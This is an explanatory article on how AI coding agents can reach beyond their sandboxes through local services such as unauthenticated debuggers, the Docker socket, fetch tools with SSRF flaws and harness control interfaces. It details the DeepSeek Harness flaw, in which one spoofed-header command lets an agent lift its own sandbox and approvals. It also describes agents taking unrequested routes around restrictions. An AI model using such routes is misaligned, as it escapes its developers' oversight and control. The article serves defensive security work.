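# How local development services let AI agents reach outside their sandboxes

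## Agent sandboxes and the services that run beside them

An AI coding agent is a language model that carries out programming tasks by running commands and calling tools. A program called the harness runs the model, passes its commands to the machine and enforces its permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two harnesses. Agents make mistakes, and text they read can mislead them, so many developers confine an agent's commands in a sandbox, which is any boundary that limits what those commands can read, change or contact. The host is the rest of the machine, including the developer's files, credentials and programs.

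Software development is hard to confine to a sandbox because a developer's machine usually runs several other programs that the agent needs to do its work. Most of these programs run on the host, with the host's privileges. Even if a sandbox correctly confines the agent's own commands, the agent can get one of these programs to do something the sandbox would have blocked.

### An ordinary development machine

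Suppose a developer is building a clinic's booking site on a laptop and asks an agent to add a page for cancelling appointments. The source code is in one folder, where the agent reads and edits files, but almost everything else the agent needs is a running program.

A container engine, such as Docker Engine, is a background program that creates and manages containers. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. The developer uses containers to run the site's supporting software, especially the database, without installing it on the laptop, and to package the finished site for a server. An agent that changes how the site starts up has to rebuild and restart those containers. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which documents the company's sandbox for agents, says agents often need to build images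 (the templates for containers) and run containers.

The development server runs the half-finished site and reloads it whenever a source file changes, and the agent requests pages from it to check whether an edit worked. The database holds invented patients and appointments. The agent queries it, adds a column when the new page needs one, and runs tests against it. A debugger connects through a debugging endpoint, a port that the site opens for it, and can pause the running site, read its variables and execute code inside it. This is often the quickest way to learn why a cancellation fails. The browser shows the page as a patient would see it, and an agent that can control the browser can click through the form by itself.

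The laptop also holds much that is unrelated to the clinic. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a guide for the university's software teams, lists cloud credentials, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), access tokens for code repositories, and access to infrastructure that can affect live systems.

The harness stands between the agent and all of this, and it has two kinds of control. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, distinguishes the technical limits of the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask the user before crossing those limits. Programs that the agent starts, such as test runners and package managers, inherit the sandbox's limits. Approval alone becomes less effective as prompts multiply. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, reports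 that users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Adding a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent could work inside it largely without asking.

### Ports, loopback and local sockets

Programs on the same machine often communicate over the network, much as they would between different machines. Each server listens on a port, a number the operating system uses to direct incoming connections to the right program. On the example machine, the development server listens on port 3000, the database on 5432 and the site's debugging endpoint on 9229, all common defaults for a JavaScript site with a PostgreSQL database.

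A listening program also has a setting for the addresses on which it accepts connections. Programs on the same machine can reach each other through the loopback address, usually written 127.0.0.1 or localhost. Loopback connections never leave the machine, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi cannot connect directly to a server that listens only on loopback. A server that listens on all addresses, often written as 0.0.0.0 in configuration files, also accepts connections through the laptop's Wi-Fi and the virtual networks that join the laptop to its containers, unless a firewall blocks them. Developers sometimes choose all addresses for convenience, for instance to open the site on a phone.

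A service that listens only on loopback is closed to other machines, but any program on the laptop can connect to it, whoever started that program. The connection alone doesn't prove which program is at the other end. A command that an agent runs directly on the host, with no network restrictions, can therefore reach the service just as the developer's own browser can.

A local socket, or Unix socket, does a similar job without a port, so rules about ports don't apply to it. It usually appears in the file system as a special file, and a program with permission to write to that file can connect to the service listening on the socket. Docker Engine accepts commands through one, called the Docker socket. Linux also has abstract Unix sockets, which have a name but no file.

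Harnesses also use sockets by design. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a Claude Code design in which sandboxed commands reach the internet only through a Unix socket connected to a proxy, which relays network traffic. The proxy runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and checks the name of each destination against an allowlist of permitted destinations.

### What each kind of sandbox separates

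Three kinds of sandbox are common. They differ in how much of the machine the agent's commands still share with everything else.

| Sandbox | Files | Processes | Network | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-level sandbox | The host's files, under rules for reading and writing | On the host; some tools hide other processes | The host's, unless a further rule or a separate network closes it off | Shared with the host |
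| Container | Its own file tree, plus any host folders the developer shares | Its own process list | Its own ports and loopback in the usual set-up | Shared with the host |
| MicroVM | Its own disk, plus any host folders the developer shares | Its own, invisible from the host | Its own | Its own |

An OS-level sandbox is a set of rules that the operating system applies to a process running directly on the host. macOS provides Seatbelt for this. On Linux, harnesses commonly use bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own copy of some resource. According to Arch Linux's manual page *BWRAP(1)*, the sandbox starts with an empty file tree, and the caller adds the folders a command needs. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, lets a process permanently give up rights for itself and for every process it later starts.

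Claude Code's sandbox is of this OS-level kind and covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The harness's own tools for reading and editing files run outside it under separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the agent extra tools, also run outside it, with the user's full access. To put all of these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or a wrapper that applies the same OS-level rules to the entire process.

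Containers use the same kernel features as bubblewrap in a more complete package. For each container, Docker creates namespaces, along with control groups that limit memory and processor time. The container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can break the isolation between them. A microVM is a small virtual machine that runs its own kernel instead. According to the University of Cambridge guide, code escaping a microVM must break through hardware-enforced virtualization to reach the host, and the usual container-escape bugs do not help with that.

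Sandboxes with stronger isolation still have deliberate openings to the host. Docker gives each agent a microVM with its own network and Docker Engine, but the agent still needs access to the source code. If the developer shares the source folder directly, the agent's edits appear on the host immediately. The developer can instead give the agent a private copy and fetch finished work from it, or share no folder at all. By default, Docker also forwards connections to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds login keys and signs with them on request. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the microVM can request a signature.

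### Confined files, open network

"Sandboxed" is a rather loose description of an agent, because files, network and sockets usually have separate settings, and a developer can block access to one and leave another open.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex on a developer's own machine confines writes to the current workspace and temporary folders and keeps the network off. One line of configuration turns the network on without changing the limit on writes. Commands then have unrestricted outbound access unless the developer also enables a filtering proxy. The default block on loopback and private addresses is part of that proxy, so without it commands can reach those addresses too. On the example machine, an agent with this setup could not edit a file in the developer's home folder, but it could connect to the database or the debugger.

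Claude Code allows the opposite combination. Anthropic treats file and network limits as independent layers, so a user can turn off the file limits and keep the network allowlist. By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but it can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files.

Landlock, a sandboxing mechanism in the Linux kernel, controls each kind of access separately. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's own documentation, lists restrictions that were added over many versions. Limits on files came first, followed by limits on TCP, the protocol that web servers and databases use, in version 4, abstract sockets in version 6, sockets with a file in version 9, and UDP, the other main network protocol, in version 10. Landlock restricts only the kinds of action that a program lists. A sandbox written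 for version 4 can therefore block every TCP connection but has no way to block the Docker socket, which is a socket with a file. Landlock's network rules also specify a port but not an address, so a rule that permits connections to port 5432 permits them to both a database on the laptop and a remote one.

Network namespaces replace the network instead of filtering it. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, each namespace has its own port numbers and abstract sockets, among other things. Bubblewrap doesn't create a network namespace by default, but when this option is on, it gives the sandbox a network with only a loopback device. "localhost" then refers to a different place inside the sandbox than outside, so a command that connects to port 5432 finds no database unless one is running inside the sandbox.

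On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code runs sandboxed commands in their own network namespace, so a direct connection to localhost cannot reach the host's servers. The macOS sandbox has no separate namespace and instead uses Seatbelt to filter out these connections. A Mac user who wants the agent to reach the development server can change one setting, but sandboxed commands can then connect to any port on localhost, including those used by the debugger and the database. The same setting lets commands listen for connections, and a command that listens on an address other than loopback will accept them from other machines.

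Developers have good reasons to loosen these limits. Under Claude Code's defaults, a sandboxed command cannot connect to the host's development server or database. Most database drivers ignore the proxy, so they fail even when their destination is on the allowlist, and the docker command does not work inside the sandbox. Anthropic's documented fix for several of these problems is to run the command outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. The strict default is sound, but it blocks much of what the clinic's booking site needs in order to run.

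### How an agent comes to act against its developer's wishes

None of this would matter much if agents only ever did what their developers wanted. They depart from it in two main ways.

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in material it reads as if the text were an instruction. The text might be on a web page, in a file from a newly downloaded repository, or in the output of a command. A model receives both the developer's request and this material as text, and the University of Cambridge guide concludes that there is no reliable way to guarantee that an agent will never be steered this way. Training helps prevent it. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7, in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, the figure was 5–6%. An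 attacker who can plant text in many places or keep trying should expect a success rate closer to the higher figure.

The other way needs no attacker, because an agent pursuing its task can take a step that nobody asked for and that the developer would have refused. If its tests fail because it cannot reach the database, it may look for another route, such as a container engine or debugger it can access. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are also better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, including paths around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting. Most such actions presumably do no damage, but the measurement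 suggests that it is fairly ordinary for agents to go beyond the request.

The two causes call for much the same sandbox design, because in both cases what matters is what the agent's commands can reach. Rashidi argues that a well-intentioned model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it prevents it, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the model's actions.

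On a developer's machine, other programs run beside the agent's sandbox. A bridging service is one that a sandboxed agent can reach and that will act outside the sandbox at the agent's request. The questions are when ordinary development tools become bridging services, what an agent can do through each of them, how often developers leave them within an agent's reach, and whether a sandbox can block access to them while still letting the agent do its work.

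## When a reachable service becomes a way out

The sandbox's limits pass to the processes that the agent's commands start, but not to programs that were already running, such as the debugger or the container engine. A request to one of these programs can therefore take effect outside the sandbox without breaking its rules.

The problem predates AI agents. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it could leak nothing to outsiders. Forbidding the program to call any other program would suffice, but Lampson considered that quite impractical. A looser rule, which Lampson named transitivity, allows calls but requires any untrusted program that is called to be confined too. Lampson was concerned only with data leaks, but the rule applies equally well to actions. An ordinary development machine does not follow it, because the sandbox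 covers the agent's commands but not the services they call.

### Four conditions

A reachable service becomes a way out when four conditions hold together:

1. **Reach.** The agent can send the service a request.
2. **Authority.** The service can do something that the sandbox stops the agent from doing, such as changing a file elsewhere on the host or contacting a site that is not on the allowlist.
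3. **Acceptance.** The service takes requests from the agent, either because it does not check its callers or because the agent passes the check.
4. **Operation.** At least one request that the service accepts makes use of that authority.

A service that meets all four conditions is a bridging service, and removing any one of them closes the route. A developer can block the port, run the service with fewer rights, require a password the agent does not have, or switch off the feature that allows the harmful operation. That operation may be a documented feature or the result of a flaw.

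The four conditions are a way of sorting the public cases, and no standard sets them out in this form. The closest published list is in GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a copy of an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. According to that entry, forwarding a request becomes a vulnerability when the intermediary's access differs from the caller's, something prevents the caller from contacting the target directly, and the caller can construct a request that the intermediary is not supposed to forward. The four conditions omit the last requirement. A debugger that runs code for a sandboxed command is working as designed, so it fits the entry poorly, but the code still runs outside the sandbox.

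### The confused deputy

The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a mishap some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. It also kept statistics on its own use, and the staff had given it permission to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

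A confused deputy is a program that a caller has led to use authority that the program has and the caller lacks. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the staff. When the compiler opened a file, it could not specify which authority it was using. Checking the file's name would not have solved this, because some users had good reason to write in that directory, the billing file was not the only sensitive file there, and the staff would have had to update the check whenever they added another.

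Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Many development services work more like Tymshare's compiler. The caller sends a name, such as a file path or a web address, and the service uses its own rights to access whatever the name refers to. A debugging endpoint with no login is a cruder case, because its only authority is the developer's and every caller can use it.

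### Server-side request forgery

MITRE's *CWE-918* defines server-side request forgery (SSRF) as a weakness in which a web server receives a URL or similar request from another component and retrieves the contents without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination. Because the request then appears to come from the server, it may pass a firewall that would have stopped the original sender. MITRE lists SSRF as a type of confused deputy and marks it as often prevalent in AI software. The entry's examples include a flaw in a toolkit for language models, which attackers used in April 2026 to scan for open ports.

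Coding agents have the same weakness in their fetch tools. A fetch tool downloads web pages for the agent, and if it runs outside the sandbox, it can reach everything on the network that the host can, including every service on loopback. DeepSeek-TUI, a terminal coding agent now called CodeWhale, had a fetch tool with a check meant to block local addresses. According to MITRE's *CodeWhale* (2026), the official record of the flaw CVE-2026-45373, the check covered hostnames that resolved to private IPv6 addresses but failed when the URL contained the IPv6 loopback address itself. According to GitHub's *DeepSeek TUI has SSRF IPV6 bypass* (2026), the flaw allowed access to restricted local resources. Version 0.8.26 fixed it. The MITRE record lists a public proof of concept but no attacks.

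The check was meant to remove the fourth condition by leaving the tool with no operation that could reach a local service. It had already failed once. OSV's *CodeWhale* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which the tool checked the first address it received, then followed redirects without checking again. Kimi Code, another coding agent, had a similar problem until version 0.27.0. According to *CVE-2026-17534* (2026), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the agent's fetch tool compared destinations with a fixed list of forbidden names and addresses but did not look up the address behind a name. Kimi Code also approved fetches automatically by default, so a prompt injection could trigger one without the developer being asked.

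All three flaws come from listing forbidden destinations, when a request can name or reach the same destination in several ways. MITRE recommends a list of permitted destinations wherever a program's destinations are known, and rates lists of forbidden ones as only moderately effective. Checking the address a name resolves to is more reliable than checking the name alone. Anthropic added such a check to Claude Code's sandbox proxy in version 2.1.284, and the proxy now refuses any allowed hostname, other than localhost, that resolves only to local addresses. DNS rebinding can also make a browser the deputy by leading it to treat a local service as part of a remote site.

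### Other ways past a sandbox

A kernel exploit, a stolen credential and a file that a trusted program later runs can do the same damage as a bridging service, but they need different fixes.

In a kernel exploit, code in the sandbox uses a flaw in the kernel to gain rights that the kernel should have denied. Patching the kernel helps, and so does moving the agent into a microVM. Neither protects a debugger that the agent can reach from inside the microVM, because the agent's requests travel through an opening left on purpose.

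An agent that reads a key or token can log in with it directly, without needing another program to act for it. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to hide from sandboxed commands, so it protects only the files and variables that the developer lists. Anthropic also offers an option called masking, in which a command sees a placeholder and the sandbox proxy inserts the real value into requests to approved hosts. The agent then cannot steal the secret, but it can still use it in requests to those hosts.

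An agent can escape its sandbox without making a request if it is allowed to write a file that a program outside the sandbox later loads and executes. Claude Code guards against the obvious cases by denying writes to shell startup files, Git hooks, editor settings and its own configuration. It cannot protect every such file, because the developer wants the agent to write code. Anthropic gives the example of a Docker Compose file, which describes a set of containers to start. If the developer exempts the compose command from the sandbox, the agent can rewrite the file and then run the command with the developer's full access.

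The clinic's booking site has the same problem. Its development server reloads each source file the agent edits and runs it on the host, whatever the network settings are. The counts in the example below exclude this route because no port or allowlist affects it.

### Six services on one machine

Suppose the laptop with the booking site is a Mac and the developer has turned on Claude Code's sandbox, which is off by default. Sandboxed commands can connect only to the sandbox proxy, whose allowlist contains a package registry and a documentation site. The debugger requires no login. The database holds invented patients, and its password is in the project folder. The database's container has no host folders mounted and cannot open connections to the outside. The harness has a fetch tool, which the developer has set to require approval before each use.

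| Service | Reach | Authority that the sandbox withholds | Acceptance | Operation that uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development server | No | Yes, the developer's own rights | Yes | No, it only returns the site's pages |
| Database | No | No, only invented records | Yes, with the password in the project | No |
| Debugging endpoint | No | Yes, the developer's own rights | Yes, it has no login | Yes, it runs code in the site |
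| Docker Engine | No | Yes, root-level rights | Yes | Yes, it starts containers |
| Sandbox proxy | Yes | Yes, the open internet | Yes | No, it relays only to allowed sites |
| Fetch tool | Yes | Yes, sites off the allowlist | Only if the developer approves | Yes, it downloads pages |

No service has a yes in all four columns, so none is a bridging service. Docker Engine and the debugger come closest, lacking only reach. Docker Engine would be the more serious of the two. Docker's *Advanced configurations* warns that an agent given the Docker socket has full access to a program with root-level privileges.

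To let the agent load and check the cancellation page, the developer now turns on the macOS setting that opens every localhost port to sandboxed commands. The development server, the database and the debugger all become reachable. Docker Engine does not, as long as it listens only on its socket and not on a port. The development server still offers no harmful operation, and the database still has nothing to expose, so the debugger is the only service that meets all four conditions. Anthropic warns in its documentation that, with this setting on, a localhost service that requires no authentication, such as a debugger, can act outside the sandbox on the command's behalf.

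That setting has no effect on Linux, where a developer might add localhost to the allowlist instead. Any command that goes through the proxy can then reach every port on the host's localhost, so the debugger becomes a bridging service here too.

The zero at the start also depended on details that a developer could easily change. If the developer had approved all fetches in advance, the fetch tool would have been a bridging service from the beginning.

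### Total reach

When a developer lets an agent reach one service instead of none, the count understates the access the agent gains. A better measure is the agent's total reach, which includes everything it can contact directly and everything that services contact for it when they accept its requests.

The idea follows the distinction between permission and authority in *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003). A program's permissions cover what it may do to things it can access directly, while its authority covers every effect it can cause, including effects it causes through other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a file, but he has the authority to read it because Alice, who does have permission, sends him copies of the text.

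Let D be the set of things that the agent can contact directly. For each service s that accepts the agent's requests, let C(s) be the set of things that s will contact on the agent's behalf. The agent's total reach, R, is the smallest set that contains D and also contains C(s) for every such service s in R. The definition refers to R itself because the agent may be able to use one service to call a second, in which case whatever the second will contact also counts.

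Before the change, the Mac's D contains the proxy and the fetch tool. The proxy adds the package registry and the documentation site, and the fetch tool adds nothing without approval, so R has four members. After the change, D also contains the development server, the database and the debugger. The debugger runs any code it receives with the developer's rights, so C(debugger) is everything the developer's account can contact, including every site on the internet, the SSH agent and the Docker socket. A sandboxed command still cannot connect to Docker Engine directly, but it can have the debugger do so. Changing one setting for one web page has therefore extended the agent's total reach to everything the developer's account can reach.

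### What an allowlist hands over

GitLab, which sells a platform for hosting and building software, applies similar reasoning to allowlists in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (August 2026). GitLab wrote it in response to an incident that July in which, by OpenAI's account, agents under test reached the internet through a package mirror that their sandbox allowed them to use. People who draw up an allowlist usually consider what data could leave through each entry. GitLab argues that they should also consider what each entry can contact, because a package mirror is a running service with its own flaws and internet connection.

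GitLab's article first makes the guarded claim that an allowlist gives the workload the reach of "any destination it can take over". It later says that "everything on that list brings its own reach with it", which overstates the case. The documentation site on the booking site's allowlist accepts connections from the agent and can presumably contact many other machines, but the agent can only download its pages. The site offers no operation that would let the agent reach those machines through it.

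Miller and Shapiro describe two ways to estimate authority. The cautious estimate is based only on which programs are connected and assumes that every program is hostile. It can prove that something is impossible, but otherwise it shows only that it may be possible. A tighter estimate also takes into account what particular programs will and will not do. GitLab's broad sentence is an overstatement because it presents a possibility from the cautious estimate as a fact.

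The "maybe" still matters, because nobody has a complete list of the operations a service offers. The flaws in OpenAI's package mirror were previously unknown, and GitLab points out that the software was closed-source, so the agents had no published code to learn from. An estimate based on documented features will therefore tend to be too low, while one based only on connections will tend to be too high. How much the difference matters depends on how good the agent is at finding flaws.

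GitLab advises blocking the administrative routes that a build client never uses, which puts those operations, including any with undiscovered flaws, out of an agent's reach. It also advises restricting the mirror's outgoing connections to the registries it serves. This reduces the mirror's authority, so an agent that takes it over gains much less. GitLab also recommends watching the mirror for unusual traffic, which removes none of the four conditions but may shorten the time that an escape route stays in use.

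### Objections to the argument

An agent can get out through a reachable service until someone fixes the problem, whoever is responsible for the repair. In DeepSeek-TUI, the fault lay with the service rather than the sandbox: the tool's address check was wrong, and its developers corrected it. The debugger, however, has no bug to correct. Leaving it without a login was reasonable while every program on the laptop acted for the developer, but stopped being reasonable when the developer added a program that was supposed to have fewer rights. Hardy reached a similar conclusion about the lost billing file: the code for writing debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff gave the compiler the extra licence.

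A service that only returns data can still do harm, as Bob's copies of Alice's file show. MITRE's record for CVE-2026-45373 gives the flaw a score of 7.4 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, so the severity comes entirely from what someone could read. The data may include a credential that lets the reader do more than read. A download can also send information out, because the remote server sees the requested address and an agent can put a secret in it. Lampson noted in 1973 that a program could similarly leak its user's data by encoding it in the bill for its services.

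The reply does hold for data that the developer wants the agent to have, such as the invented patient records. If the developer loaded a copy of the clinic's real records to track down a bug, the database would become a second bridging service without any change to its software.

The strongest objection is that a local service gives away nothing new, because every program on the laptop already runs under the developer's account. This is true for an agent without a sandbox, which can already change any file the developer can, so the debugger adds little. Ordinary operating systems generally work this way. Miller and Shapiro complain that a game of solitaire runs with all of its user's authority and could search the user's email.

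A sandboxed program runs under the developer's account but without many of the developer's rights. Many local services cannot tell that a caller is sandboxed. They check only which account it runs under, or whether the connection comes from the same machine, so a sandboxed command that can connect will often pass either test.

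## Localhost trust and the agent tool's own control interface

The harness is often a local service too. Many harnesses have a browser page that sends the user's commands to the harness through a control interface, which is a web or socket interface on the same machine. The user can use it to start tasks, answer permission prompts and, in some products, choose how tightly the sandbox confines a session. An agent that can send commands through the same interface can switch off its own sandbox, so it doesn't need a debugger or a container engine to escape it.

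A control interface nearly always meets two of the four conditions for a way out of the sandbox, because it has authority over the agent's session and is designed to change it. The agent can be kept out only by preventing it from reaching the interface or by making the interface refuse its requests. Advisories and reports published between January and September 2026 described flaws in the local interfaces of six agent tools. In each case, the interface accepted a caller it should have refused.

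### What a loopback connection used to prove

Other machines cannot connect to loopback, so developers of local services could assume that any connection came from the user or a program the user had started. A login seemed to add trouble without adding safety. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), a report by a company that sells access controls for AI agents, describes this assumption in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on its user's computer. The company later found the same assumption in the coding agent Cline, which it says treated any connection from the local machine as coming from Cline's own interface.

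WICG, a community group that develops web standards, applies the same reasoning in its current draft browser standard, *Local Network Access*, which limits the connections websites can make to a user's machine and local network. The draft exempts requests from loopback because software on the device is "already in the most privileged vantage point on the user's network". This makes sense for a browser, since a program already running on the device doesn't need the browser's help to reach a local port.

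A sandbox is meant to keep the agent's commands from acting with the user's full authority. If it leaves the host's loopback open, however, those commands connect from the same address as the developer's browser, so a local service can no longer rely on the address to establish that the caller is the user.

### Two attacks from the browser

Browsers weakened the assumption long before coding agents existed. A browser runs under the user's account and executes code from every site the user opens. Chao, a Google Chrome engineer, writes that websites can abuse the browser as a "confused deputy" with access to the local network and to software on the user's machine. Websites can do this in two ways, which need different defences.

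The simpler way is for a script on a web page to make the browser contact a local port. For ordinary web requests, the browser's same-origin policy gives some protection. It lets a page freely read replies only from its own origin, meaning the same protocol, hostname and port. But the policy doesn't block every request, and a local server may act on one even if the page never sees the reply. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery.

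WebSockets are long-lived, two-way connections, which suit an interface that shows an agent's progress as it happens. As Layani explains in *Cross the Cline* (2026), the same-origin restrictions on ordinary requests don't cover WebSockets, so a page from any site could traditionally open one to localhost and send and receive data. The browser does attach an Origin header naming the page's site, but the server has to check it and refuse the connection itself.

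The other way is DNS rebinding, which exploits the link between a site's name and its network address. The browser loads a page from the attacker's domain, and the attacker then changes the domain's DNS record to point to the user's own machine. Because browsers compare origins by name, the browser treats the local service as part of the attacker's site, and the page can both send requests to the service and read its replies.

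The local server can tell the two attacks apart by their headers. Every web request carries a Host header containing the hostname from the requested URL. During DNS rebinding, this is the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only names such as localhost will reject the request. When a page connects to localhost directly, the Host header is correct, so the server needs to check the Origin header instead.

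A secret token works against both. The server gives the token only to its real interface and refuses any caller without it. Heroku, a company that hosts web applications, describes a version for WebSockets in which the server issues a ticket and records it. When the client connects, the server checks that the ticket has not expired or been used before.

| Defence | Web page opening a WebSocket | DNS rebinding | Command-line program |
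|---|---|---|---|
| Host check | No effect, the header correctly names localhost | Blocks it | No effect, the program writes the header |
| Origin check | Blocks it | Partial, browsers leave the header out of some same-origin requests | No effect, the program writes the header |
| Secret token | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it if the program cannot obtain the token |
| Local Network Access | The browser asks the user | The browser asks the user | No effect, the program does not use the browser |

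### The browser's permission prompt

Local Network Access moves part of the defence from the local server into the browser. A public website needs the user's permission to connect to a loopback or local network address. The browser checks the address it actually connects to and repeats the check for each new connection, so a site can't avoid it by pointing a domain name at a local address.

Chrome introduced the permission in stages. Chrome for Developers (2025) announced an opt-in test in June 2025 that did not yet cover WebSockets. According to *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets*, a guide from the network-testing software company Visualware, Chrome 142 began restricting ordinary requests in October 2025, and Chrome 147 extended the restrictions to WebSockets in April 2026. In between, Chrome 145 split the permission in two, as Chao (2026) had proposed in *Intent to Ship*. A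 user can now let a site reach a printer on the local network without also letting it reach software on the laptop. In September 2026, Chrome added Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads, to the list of restricted requests (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

Firefox turned the restrictions on later, for all users in version 153 on 21 July 2026, and extended them to WebSockets in version 154 in August (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2026). Safari's engine, WebKit, was further behind. In July, Gower was still adding the check itself, and WebKit had no prompt to show the user (*Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, 2026).

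The protection a permission prompt gives depends on how users answer it. In *Local Network Access Standard*, a university evaluation, van Ieperen warned that frequent false alarms could teach users to accept every prompt. Some harmless sites will certainly trigger it. In the discussion under Chromestatus's *Intent to Ship* (2026), the notice for the WebSocket change, a Chrome engineer mentioned evidence that websites open such connections to detect fraud. Van Ieperen also found a way to bypass the permission, which relied on the browser attempting an encrypted local connection before it displayed the prompt.

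WICG's standard describes the permission as a mitigation that cannot fully prevent attacks on local services, and says the makers of those services are still responsible for security. The standard also exempts loopback, so a page served from the developer's own machine can contact other local ports without a prompt.

### Why a command-line program passes

Host and Origin checks work against web pages because the browser fills in both headers and a page's script cannot change them. A command-line program that connects directly to the server can put any value in them. The 2011 standard for WebSockets, by Fette and Melnikov, warns that programs other than browsers can send a fake Origin header and mislead the server. Heroku calls the header "essentially advisory" for such programs. Local Network Access does not affect these programs, because only browsers enforce it.

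A local server can therefore block every hostile website and still accept a sandboxed command.

### DeepSeek Harness

DeepSeek Harness is an open-source coding harness that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in August 2026. It had more than 215,000 GitHub stars within weeks, according to *CVE-2026-82533*, a report by OX Security, the company that discovered the flaw. The user works in a browser page, which sends instructions to the harness through a web interface that listens on loopback.

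The harness ran the agent's commands in an OS-level sandbox, using bubblewrap, Landlock or Seatbelt depending on the platform. The sandbox restricted where commands could write files but left the network open. On Linux, bubblewrap gave the commands a separate process list but kept them in the host's network namespace. On macOS, the Seatbelt profile allowed everything by default and then restricted writes. On either system, a sandboxed command could connect to any port on the host's loopback, including the harness's own control interface. Ordinary shell commands ran without approval, which the harness required only when the agent requested permission to leave the sandbox.

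The control interface had no login. The harness accepted a request if its Host header contained a loopback name or a name on a configured list. OX Security found that this check stopped DNS rebinding, as intended. However, a sandboxed command could supply an acceptable name.

With a single command, the agent could give its own session full access and turn off approval prompts, so every later command ran outside the sandbox without the user's approval. The flaw worked on the default settings and required neither a password nor network exposure. An attacker needed only to get the agent to run one command, which a successful prompt injection does. VulnCheck's *DeepSeek Harness < 0.1.2-alpha.1 Authentication Bypass via Host Header Spoofing*, the formal advisory, rates the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and classes it as reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision.

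The session log contained no approval request and recorded the user as the source of the change. The harness could not distinguish the agent's shell from the person at the keyboard. A developer who checked the log after an incident would have found the sandbox's removal attributed to them.

OX Security also tested whether the sandbox had been working before the escape. On one machine, the researchers created two sessions with the same default settings and ran the same command in each, attempting to write to a folder outside the workspace. The only difference was that one session had first used the control interface to lift its confinement. Its write succeeded, while the sandbox blocked the other session's write. This rules out the possibility that the sandbox was off or badly configured on the test machine. The test covered the harness and not the model, so it doesn't measure how often an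 agent would use the control interface this way, whether through prompt injection or on its own initiative.

Because the harness required no login, anyone who could reach its port from another machine, for instance if the developer had forwarded it, could also control the agent and download every stored conversation.

Both accounts fault the harness for relying on the header instead of the connection's real source address. Checking the address would have stopped a stranger who connected directly from another machine, but not the sandboxed agent, whose connection did come from loopback. It is also a weak test for traffic that arrives through a tunnel or proxy on the same machine, because the last hop is local. For an agent sandbox, the lack of a login was therefore a more basic fault than the choice of header.

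On 24 August 2026, OX Security reported the flaw to VulnCheck, which is authorized to assign CVE numbers. Version 0.1.2-alpha.1 fixed it three days later. The researchers tested that version on 30 August and confirmed the fix, and the CVE entry followed on 8 September. Neither account describes how the new version recognizes its user.

Two of the four conditions, reach and acceptance, could have been removed here. Claude Code's separate network namespace on Linux removes reach, but it also cuts the agent off from the development server. Requiring a secret on the control interface would remove acceptance with much less inconvenience to the developer, since the harness can open its own page with the secret already in place.

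### Web pages as callers

Four other cases show different ways an interface can wrongly trust its caller. In three of them the caller was a web page, so those three are not strictly sandbox escapes, but they involved the same mistaken assumption.

| Tool | Caller that got in | What the interface relied on | Condition that the safeguards failed to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | Sandboxed command | The Host header | Reach and acceptance |
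| Cline | Page in the developer's browser | The connection being local | Acceptance |
| OpenClaw | Page in the developer's browser | A password, with unlimited guesses for local callers | Acceptance |
| AutoGen Studio | Page in the agent's browser | The Origin header | Acceptance and operation |
| AI SDK tool relay | Untrusted code in the sandbox | Text in the caller's command line | Acceptance |

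Cline had the least protection. Its kanban feature, a board for managing agents' tasks, ran a local server that accepted WebSocket connections without checking their origin or requiring a token. A website the developer visited could read file paths, task descriptions and the agent's chat history as they changed. It could also stop a running agent's work or type instructions into its terminal, and the agent treated those instructions as the developer's own. Layani gives the flaw a severity of 9.7 out of 10 and reports that version 0.1.66 fixed it. GitLab lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-44211* (2026).

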